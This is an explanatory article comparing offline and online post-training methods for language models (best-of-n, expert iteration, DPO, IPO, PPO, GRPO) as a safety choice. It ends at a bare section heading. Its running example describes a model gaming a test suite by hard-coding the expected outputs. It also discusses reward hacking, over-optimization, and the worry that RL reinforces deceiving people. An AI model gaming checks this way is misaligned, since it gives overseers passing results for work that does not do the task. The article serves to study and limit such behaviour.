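# Offline versus online policy optimization as a safety design choice

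## What is the difference between offline and online training?

Offline and online training both use scores to improve a language model after its initial training on text. In offline training, developers collect and score a batch of answers before they start changing the model, which learns only from that batch. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and a scoring system scores each new batch before the model learns from it. Developers use both methods in post-training, the stage that turns a system that only continues text into a chatbot or a coding tool.

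Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that offline methods are much simpler and cheaper. The usual question is therefore whether online training is worth the extra expense. The choice may also matter for safety. Scores never measure exactly what developers want, and a model trained hard enough on a flawed score can learn to score well without doing the intended task. Producing the data separately from the training steps might change how or how soon this happens.

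### One example and the basic terms

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and its prompt includes three example tests. A test suite runs the model's code on those same three tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists this sort of check as one of three kinds of "verifiable" reward, along with matching a known answer and checking a constraint such as the format.

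Given the prompt, the model assigns some probability to every possible program, and it writes one by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a rule for choosing actions, such as this one, is called a policy. It is written π(y|x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this probability as the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before this stage of training.

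The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a test suite, but it can also be a judge model or users pressing a thumbs-up button. When nobody can write a test for a quality, such as helpfulness, developers often train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

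Suppose the model writes eight programs. One sorts the list and finds the median correctly. Another uses three if-statements to return the expected outputs for the three tests, and gives wrong answers for any other list. Both score 1, and the other six score 0. The score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is whether the function computes medians. The program made of if-statements is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward without achieving the true goal.

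If the pass rate keeps rising while the share of functions that really work falls, the run has reached over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern for learned reward models. People can't rate every answer, so experiments on over-optimization often use a stand-in for the true reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers, and a much smaller proxy reward model learns from its labels.

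The usual measure of how much training has changed a policy's probabilities is the KL divergence from the reference policy. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. If the reference policy wrote hard-coded programs one time in eight, and the trained policy writes only those programs, in the same proportions as before, then each has become eight times as likely. The KL divergence is therefore log 8, or about 2.1 nats. A large KL divergence can occur with a better model or a worse one.

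### Copying the answers that pass

The simplest way to train on the eight programs is filtered imitation. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, call it RAFT and break it into three steps; other papers call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Sample n answers to each prompt. Score them and keep only the ones with the highest reward. Then train the policy to make the kept answers more likely, by maximizing

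Σ log π(y|x), summed over the kept answers.

This is maximum likelihood, the same objective as in ordinary training on text. In the example, developers keep the two passing programs and discard the other six. Each update raises the probability of both the proper median function and the hard-coded one, because both are in the kept set and the loss contains no other information about them. The failing programs are not in the loss, so they lose probability only because the passing ones gain it. When developers keep only the top-scoring answer out of n, the selection rule is called best-of-n.

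*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides a clean example of offline training. The untrained base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt in a single round of sampling. A checker removed the wrong answers, and the model then trained on the rest for several passes. This is offline because all the sampling and scoring finished before the first update.

Expert iteration repeats this process in rounds. After the policy has trained on the two passing programs, the new policy generates the next eight, the tests score those, and the policy trains on whatever passes. The loss stays the same, and only the model generating the answers changes. Xiong and colleagues note that in a variant called STaR, each round of training starts from the original model instead of the latest one. Meta used expert iteration for its chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), each stage sampled several answers per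 prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and kept the highest-scoring answer.

### Learning from stored pairs

Offline preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better (w) and one worse (l), such as a program that passes its tests and one that fails. The model generates no new answers during the updates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO.

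The derivation starts from the objective behind most training on human preferences, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from that policy. The exact solution is a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the reference policy reweighted towards answers with high reward. Solving for the reward gives β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula is used to compare two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the reward with the policy's own probabilities and drop the separate reward model.

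Write h(y) for log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is how much more likely an answer has become since the start. The DPO loss on one pair is then

−log σ(β[h(w) − h(l)]).

Each update computes the probability of both stored programs under the current policy and the reference policy, then takes a gradient step that raises log π for the passing program and lowers it for the failing one. The size of the gradient depends on the factor σ(β[h(l) − h(w)]). Both values of h start at zero, so the factor starts at one half. It grows if the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as h(w) rises further above h(l). The factor never reaches zero, so widening this gap always lowers the loss a little more.

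IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, gives the gap a finite target instead. In the form printed in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, the loss is

(β[h(w) − h(l)] − 1/2)².

This loss is zero when the gap equals 1/(2β), and it rises again if the gap grows larger. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats, so the odds of the passing program against the failing one should end up about 148 times their value under the reference policy, and no higher.

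### Learning from each fresh batch

PPO-style training begins every cycle with new answers. It builds on the policy gradient method, which samples an answer, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. Xiong and colleagues point out that strict on-policy training needs new data after every gradient step. When the data are programs, generating them is slow, so developers would rather take several steps on each batch.

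PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes this workable. Keep a copy of the policy as it was when it wrote the batch, π_old. For each token, track the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability under π_old. The objective, which training maximizes, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the answer did than expected. PPO trains a second network to supply the expectation. The clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits, and Mroueh works out what this does. For an answer with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε. For one with a negative advantage, it stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a passing program that had a probability of 10% gets no further push from this batch after it reaches 12%. Then the batch goes, the current policy becomes the new π_old, and it writes more programs.

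Clipping limits how far the policy moves from π_old, but π_old changes with every batch, so clipping does not limit total drift. Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The penalty subtracts β · log[π/π_ref] from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes it as the standard way to reduce over-optimization of a reward model. The penalty is optional, and Chaudhry set β to zero.

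GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipped ratio and throws out PPO's second network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

With two passes out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73, including the hard-coded one, and each failing program gets −0.58. If seven of the eight had passed, the one failure would get −2.65 and each pass only +0.38, because each program with the rarer result always gets more weight. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. Unlike filtered imitation, this method uses the failing programs to lower the probability of producing them. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question,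 made one update per batch, and put the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, in the loss instead of the reward.

### What "offline" and "online" run together

So far the two words seem to name the ends of one scale. In the literature they cover three separate choices:

- which version of the policy wrote the answers
- whether anything scores new answers during training
- whether anyone ever corrects the evaluator

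Authors differ a lot in which of these they mean. Zhao and colleagues use "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe who or what wrote the answers, and say this distinction is related to offline versus online but not the same. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy if a later round reuses it. The data lag is the number of updates between sampling an answer and training on it.

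Other definitions depend on whether new data or preference labels can be collected during training. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reserves "offline" for learning exclusively from a fixed dataset, and warns that the related term "batch" learning sometimes includes collecting new data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls an algorithm online if it can keep querying the source of preference labels during training.

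The terms "offline" and "online" can also describe the evaluator. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposes "iterated online RLHF", in which people compare answers from the latest policies, the developers retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and a new policy trains against the result. "Online" here mainly means that the evaluator gets corrected. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classes on-policy training against a learned reward model as "offline model-based RL", because the rewards come from a model and not from the people it imitates. Most other authors would call the same PPO run online. Both uses are valid, but a reader who doesn't notice the difference will get very confused.

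The terms "offline" and "online" are clearest when they describe the training data. Training is offline if the policy updates only on answers collected and scored before the updates began, and online if it updates on answers sampled from its current version or a very recent one. Both definitions apply regardless of which evaluator scores the answers.

The definitions of offline and online training don't specify a loss either. Tang and colleagues used the same IPO loss for both, taking answer pairs from a fixed dataset offline and generating both answers with the current policy online. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) applies a policy-gradient method, normally used online, to stored, human-written code. Its justification is that a model pre-trained on human text is already close to the policy that produced such data, which seems plausible early in training but less so once training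 has moved the model away from that policy. Cheng and colleagues use one regression loss for demonstrations, fresh rollouts and old rollouts together. Its target for an answer contains only the reward, the reference policy's probability and a constant for the prompt, so it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) is an odder case. It trains a model by maximum likelihood on rollouts saved from an online run. The run had 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts each, and each update in the later training uses the rollouts from one step. The answers come from a series of improving policies, as in online training, but the later training is offline by the definition above because it doesn't score any new answers.

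| Method | Who wrote the answers | Scoring of new answers during training | Correction of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation, one round | Reference policy | None | None |
| Expert iteration | Policy at the start of the current round | Between rounds | Optional, between rounds, as in *Llama 2* |
| DPO and IPO on stored pairs | Reference policy, another model or people | None | None |
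| DPO and IPO in online form | Current or recent policy | Throughout | Optional |
| PPO | Current policy, or one a few updates old | Throughout | Optional |
| GRPO | Current policy, or one a few updates old | Throughout | Optional, as in the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* |
| Replay of archived rollouts | Successive policies of an earlier online run | None | None |
| Policy gradient on stored code | Human programmers | None | None |

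### From one round to many

Expert iteration can fall almost anywhere between offline and online training, depending on how many rounds it uses. With a single round, it is filtered imitation, which is offline. Splitting the same number of updates into more rounds reduces the lag between the policy that generates the answers and the policy being trained. With one update per round, every answer comes from the current policy, so the training is online.

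At that point even the update is the same. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the plain policy gradient is the average of r(y) · ∇log π(y|x) over programs sampled from the current policy. Failing programs contribute nothing, so the average equals the maximum-likelihood gradient on the passing programs, up to a scale factor. PPO and GRPO add clipping, advantages and, optionally, a KL penalty.

Chaudhry's runs, all on the same 73 prompts, show how much training methods can differ in how often they sample new answers. Single-round filtered imitation made 1,664 updates on answers from the base model. The iterated version sampled new answers in each of three rounds and made about 650 updates per round. GRPO made 300 updates and sampled a new batch for each one. *Llama 2* describes the differences between rejection sampling and PPO as "less pronounced" because Meta repeated the sampling with updated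 models.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how online DPO training was by changing s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates answers. At s = ∞, all answers come from the starting model, and at s = 1, training is fully online. They also tested s = 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. In asynchronous training, where some machines generate answers while others update the policy, the hardware setup itself causes some lag between the policy and the model generating answers.

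### Freezing the data and freezing the reward

A frozen reward signal is an evaluator, or a set of stored scores, that nobody corrects while the policy trains on it. Offline training often uses one, and so does most online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same off-the-shelf reward model for open-ended requests and the same answer checker for mathematics at every value of s. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, the online runs used a reward model trained on the same stored pairs that the offline runs trained on directly. The online policy kept generating new answers, but no new human judgements were added during training.

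In the programming example, the offline run applies the three tests once, to programs written by the reference policy. If none of those programs is hard-coded, the stored data contain no reward for hard-coding, which affects how far such an exploit can spread. The online run applies the same tests to every batch, so a hard-coded program that first appears at update 400 will pass and earn a reward.

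Suppose a developer spots the problem and adds a fourth, hidden test. In the online run, every later batch has to pass all four tests. An offline developer can also add the test by running it on the stored programs, dropping the ones that fail and training again, without new answers from the model. Correcting a learned reward model takes more work. The iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* builds new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest answers, mixes in 10% of the old data, and then continues training the policy against the updated reward model. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Evaluator staleness is this loss of accuracy in an unchanged evaluator as the policy's answers move away from the ones the evaluator was built on.

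## Why might a fixed dataset limit reward hacking?

An exploit that is missing from a fixed dataset receives no reward during training, even if the evaluator would have scored it highly. The safety benefit depends on how rare the exploit is and how often developers repeat the sampling.

### Less room to explore

Leong (2024) asked a version of this question on the forum LessWrong, in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* The question came from a worry that reinforcement learning strengthens any method of reaching the objective that works when the model tries it, including deceiving people. If so, developers might do better to use as little reinforcement learning as possible and rely on imitation.

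A user called porby answered that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to be the problem, and that what matters is how far the optimizer can stray from what the designers intended. Porby's example is a two-legged machine that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometers away. If the only reward comes at the summit, the machine can earn it by getting there in any way, including exploiting the physics simulation to launch itself across the world. If the reward depends on every step, down to the position of each toe, far fewer behaviors score well. Porby added, without numbers or experiments, that offline reinforcement learning from an immutable dataset gives the optimizer less room to explore, which makes many of the apparent risks "far less accessible".

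Porby also pointed out that online exploration is limited when rewards are rare, because the optimizer hardly ever samples one and so has nothing to learn from. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point mathematically, showing that with pass/fail rewards, the estimated policy gradient is zero unless the batch contains an answer that passes. An exploit with probability p takes 1/p samples to find on average, whether the training is online or offline.

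Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread that without reinforcement learning, developers might need a much smarter model to get the same usefulness. Greenblatt thinks a high fraction of the danger is proportional to how smart the model is, so avoiding reinforcement learning could produce a riskier model. Greenblatt would rather cut two kinds of reinforcement learning: training that teaches strategies people don't understand or wouldn't think of, and training on outcomes where the model actually exploits the feedback a non-trivial fraction of the time. On this view, a fair comparison should hold usefulness constant, which is much harder than holding the number of updates constant.

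A fixed dataset can limit reward hacking only relative to the policy that generated it. Another commenter asked why imitation should be safer at all, since a developer could train one policy with reinforcement learning and then train a second model to copy it. The second model's training is offline, but its data contain whatever the first policy discovered, so if the first policy exploits its tests half the time, a perfect copy does too.

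### The cap on one round of selection

For filtered imitation, simple counting makes porby's intuition exact. Best-of-n can return an answer y only if y is among the n samples. Each sample has probability π_ref(y) of being y, so the probability that y turns up at all is at most n times that. If π_n is the distribution of the selected answers, then

π_n(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y).

This inequality doesn't depend on the evaluator's scores, so however high an exploit scores, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times as often as the reference policy generates it. The same cap applies to a whole family of answers, such as every program that hard-codes its tests, because the inequality still holds when the family's probabilities are added up.

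*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n answers. When no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For a top-scoring answer with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about np when np is small.

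Keeping only the top-scoring fraction q of all answers gives a similar cap. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/q, so keeping the best sixteenth has the same cap as best-of-16.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this way of choosing as a design for AI agents and called it quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as an agent that takes a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person would be likely to do, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. An agent that looks for the single best action may find a strange and harmful shortcut, which a quantilizer is much less likely to pick if people rarely take it.

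Suppose each action causes some amount of harm, possibly zero, that the utility function leaves out. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and the limit rises to 100 times for one that picks from the top 1%. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

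That may not be very reassuring if the base distribution is bad. If one in a thousand ordinary actions is a disaster, as many as one in ten of the top 1% could be. MIRI also lists repeated games as a weakness, possibly because an agent that picks each of ten moves from the top 10% of options for that move can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

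Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizers have the best guarantee and tested them on three simulated tasks. In theory, their guarantee is best when the proxy reward may overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, imitating everything or maximizing the proxy has a better guarantee.

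In one of three tasks, the proxy reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained online with PPO leaned forward and fell over. Carey's quantilizers instead copied the highest-scoring of 3,835 recorded attempts by people. On true reward, quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. The quantilizer that kept the top 1% of the hopper attempts also clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are evidence that fixed data can help against a bad proxy, but the data came from people who presumably knew what they were supposed to be doing, an advantage that a language model's own samples lack.

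The cap also limits how useful the method is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing a generative model takes a lot of computation for little optimization, and probably can't compete with training bigger models for longer. Keeping one answer in 16 provides four bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Greenblatt's worry applies here too, because the alternative is a bigger model.

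### Why the KL divergence can hide a rare exploit

For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.83 nats at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, not the exact value as many papers had assumed. In their simplest example, where a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula's value keeps growing with n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a wider family of measures, the Rényi divergences, with a bound of log n at one extreme.

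The cap limits rare answers much more tightly than a KL divergence of 1.83 nats does. A policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a single answer from one in a million to about 16%, whereas best-of-16 can't raise it above 0.0016%. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand in how much they amplify a rare exploit. Comparing offline and online runs only at equal KL divergence would miss this difference.

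### Five rounds of best-of-16

Expert iteration repeats the selection, so the cap rises to n^k after k rounds if each new policy copies the distribution of selected answers perfectly. Two rounds of best-of-16 are then the same as one round of best-of-256, because the final answer is the best of 16 answers that were each the best of 16.

Take an exploit that the reference policy writes one time in a million and that always gets the highest score.

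| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single round | Probability of the exploit | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n = 1 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | n = 16 | 0.0016% | 1.8 |
| 2 | n = 256 | 0.026% | 4.5 |
| 3 | n = 4,096 | 0.41% | 7.3 |
| 4 | n = 65,536 | 6.3% | 10.1 |
| 5 | n = 1,048,576 | 65% | 12.9 |

After two rounds, a reviewer who reads 100 answers has about a 2.5% chance of seeing the exploit. After four rounds the reviewer is almost certain to see it, and after five the exploit appears in most of the model's answers. Five rounds need only 80 samples in total for each answer kept, while the same selection in a single round would take an impractical million.

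Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a similar result for softer selection. In their model, a user tends to pick the highest-reward output out of K, and the next model trains on the picks. Each round multiplies any output's probability by less than K. When K is very large, t rounds give the same policy as maximizing the reward with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, so each extra round amounts to weakening the penalty. With enough rounds, the model produces only outputs with the maximum reward. Repeated imitation can therefore produce the same policy as reinforcement learning, even though each round changes the policy by a limited amount.

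Ferbach and colleagues also studied mixing data from the original distribution into each round, which slows the process a lot. If half of every round's training data came from the reference policy, the exploit in the table would reach about 3.4% after five rounds instead of 65%.

The example assumes that the exploit beats every honest answer, but on a test suite a hard-coded program often only ties with a correct one. When they tie, repeated selection converges on the reference policy's passing answers in their original proportions. If a quarter of honest attempts pass, the exploit's probability on that prompt can never exceed about four in a million, however many rounds there are. If no honest attempt passes, the exploit is the only passing answer, so its probability goes to 1. Developers should therefore worry most about prompts that the model can't solve honestly.

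All these figures also assume an unlimited supply of samples. A dataset with 10,000 prompts and 16 samples for each has 160,000 samples, so a one-in-a-million exploit has about a 15% chance of appearing in it. Otherwise, filtered imitation has no exploit to copy. But if the exploit appears, it will usually be one of the 10,000 kept answers, or 0.01% of them, which is 100 times its original rate and well over the limit of 16. That limit holds on average over all the datasets the reference policy might have produced, but a single dataset can exceed it.

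Repeated sampling gives the exploit more chances to appear. If its probability stays at one in a million until it first appears, five rounds of 160,000 samples have about a 55% chance of including it. An online run with 1,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts, the size of the archived run in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, has about a 98% chance. A single offline dataset of 4.1 million samples would have the same chance, but the offline developer selects from it only once, while in the online run the exploit becomes more likely in later batches and earns more reward there.

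### Many small steps

An online step is usually gentler than a round of best-of-16. In an idealized version, each step maximizes reward with a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the current one. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives the exact solution. It has the same form as the one behind DPO, with the current policy in place of the reference policy:

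π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z_t,

where η is the step size and Z_t rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose η is 0.01, the exploit earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. One step multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 1.01. It takes 277 such steps to match the factor of 16 from one round of selection.

But PPO-style runs can take thousands of steps, and the exponents add across steps. After 1,000 steps the odds are 22,000 times higher, and the one-in-a-million exploit has a probability of about 2%. By step 1,400 the exploit makes up more than half of the answers. Expert iteration compounds in the same way, but in much larger steps. Single-round filtered imitation is safer here mainly because it stops after one round.

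A KL penalty towards the original model restores a cap on how much more likely an answer can become. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that under the best possible policy with such a penalty, the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their proxy rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was. At β = 0.36 this is the same cap as best-of-16. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, and at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 72 billion. *DeepSeekMath* uses GRPO, which rescales rewards, so the last figure is only a rough guide, but a cap anywhere near that size would not stop a one-in-a-million exploit from becoming common.

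Developers have a good reason not to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the base model. Huang and colleagues show that this penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward. They recommend periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy, which keeps each stage close to its starting point. This helps the model learn, but it also removes the cap on how far the policy can move from the base model over the whole run.

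A rare exploit would probably grow less smoothly than the exponential formula predicts. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which a basic policy-gradient method drives the probability of the best answer close to zero even as the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. They treat this as a failure because the best answer is normally the one developers want. If the best-scoring answer were an exploit, the same dynamics would delay it. Their remedy, resetting the reference, would presumably also keep the exploit probable enough for training to find.

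In practice, though, online runs do move far from the original model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), reinforcement learning on a checker raised a small Qwen3 model's score for following constraints from 22 to 41. But rated answer quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the average log-likelihood of the answers under the original model fell from −1.50 to −5.91. Best-of-n would rarely produce such answers, because it can only choose among the original model's answers.

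The same experiments included a version with a bonus for answers whose likelihood stayed within a set range. Quality held up at 4.01, but the constraint score only reached 29, about a third of the original gain. Some of the missing gain was presumably hacking. Even so, the result closely resembles the trade-off Greenblatt described, in which more cautious training gives a less capable model. Simply rewarding high likelihood didn't work either. The answers became more than three times as long as the original model's, and quality fell to 1.91.

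### When the cap fails

A cap on amplification does little to prevent an exploit that is already common. If the reference policy hard-codes tests one time in eight, and hard-coding always scores highest, a single round of best-of-16 sampling raises the share of hard-coded solutions to 88%. This happens entirely offline, without the model having to discover a new exploit.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. With more candidates, the evaluator is more likely to have overrated the winning answer. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as the number of candidates, n, grows or changes direction exactly once. It can rise and then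 fall, as in some measured best-of-n curves, or fall from the start. A developer can therefore over-optimize within a single round by choosing too large an n.

The caps also assume perfect copying, with each answer treated as a separate entry in a table, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. A model that trains on a few hard-coded programs may learn to hard-code in general, even on prompts where none of the kept answers were hard-coded. If developers keep one answer per prompt and make many passes over the data, the model can also memorize that answer, and its probability on that prompt approaches 1 however unlikely it was before. Carey warns of a similar gap between theory and practice for quantilizers, which have only samples from the base distribution and only approximate the distribution they are supposed to copy. The model can also turn out safer than the caps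 imply, since a network may learn very little from one odd example in 10,000.

Offline preference training doesn't have this cap, even in theory. DPO can widen the gap between two stored answers while lowering the probability of both. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may include exploits that nobody sampled or scored.

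## Can a model over-optimize a fixed set of scored answers?

A model can over-optimize a fixed dataset. In offline preference training, this can happen before the model has seen every stored pair once, even though there is no evaluator scoring its answers during the updates for it to exploit.

### An early peak in quality

The main evidence comes from a 2024 paper on scaling laws, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate good summaries, then ran one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries. They compared three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches 1/β. For each loss they tried seven values of β, from loose to strict. GPT-4 then judged how often the models'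 summaries of 256 held-out posts beat the summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The runs with loose settings did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per update, 25% of the epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

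Larger models over-optimized less. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target for the gap may partly explain this. Three small models are a weak basis for predictions about much larger ones, though a check with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on dialogue data gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC. Developers still use offline DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, applies it to a research agent, using about 21,000 pairs built from answers that another language model scored.

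The curves resemble those from online training against a learned reward model. A formula from that earlier work, R(d) = d(a − b log d), also fits the offline win rates. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the match is weak evidence about the cause.

The decline didn't show up in the usual training statistics. A DPO policy is also a reward model, with β · h(y) as the implicit reward for answer y, so developers can check how often this reward ranks a pair of answers the way people did. Under DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. Under IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no better at predicting quality. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization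 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop. To find where quality peaks, a developer has to sample new answers and judge them.

Correcting one visible symptom of over-optimization may not help either. DPO often makes answers longer, so Rafailov and colleagues tried a version that penalizes length. It still over-optimized, possibly more than standard DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a general account of how fixing one bias in a reward can redirect optimization towards others, and extends it to DPO.

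### Differences without levels

The DPO loss depends only on the difference h(w) − h(l), which is how much more the better answer has gained than the worse one. It sets no level for either. Suppose the reference policy gives a passing program a probability of 10%, a failing program 10%, and all other programs together 80%. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Passing program | Failing program | All other programs |
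|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Policy A | 30% | 3% | 67% |
| Policy B | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

Both policies make the passing program ten times as likely as the failing one, so they have the same DPO loss. But Policy B almost never writes the passing program. It puts nearly all of its probability on programs outside the pair, whose quality the loss doesn't measure. Changing β doesn't distinguish A from B, because it only multiplies the same difference for both.

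A dataset can leave open how the model divides probability among answers, however long training lasts. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest when these two answers are equally likely. Each can have a probability of one half, or both can drop to zero while the third answer, which was never compared with anything, gets all the probability.

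The trouble comes from gaps in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy if the sampling distribution gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. But that result concerns the loss averaged over the whole distribution, and real datasets contain comparisons of only a tiny fraction of the possible summaries of a Reddit post.

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every answer. A small recurrent network picks one of three branches, then one of three more, so it has nine possible paths. They trained it to imitate three paths, then applied each of the three losses to one stored preference between two of the imitated paths. With every loss, the network ended up giving substantial probability to paths outside the stored pair, usually concentrated on a few of them. The preferred path often became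 less likely too.

The pattern appeared at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, but the results were noisy, and in some DPO runs the preferred path kept much of its probability. This variation would be expected if many policies fit the data equally well and chance decides between them. Training on a single preference is also a deliberately extreme case, and a language model trained on 92,000 pairs has more data to learn from.

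This kind of over-optimization isn't quite reward hacking, because no score pulls the policy towards exploits in particular. It could raise the probability of an exploit that nobody sampled, but it could also raise the probability of nonsense, or of a better answer than any in the dataset.

### When preferred answers become less likely

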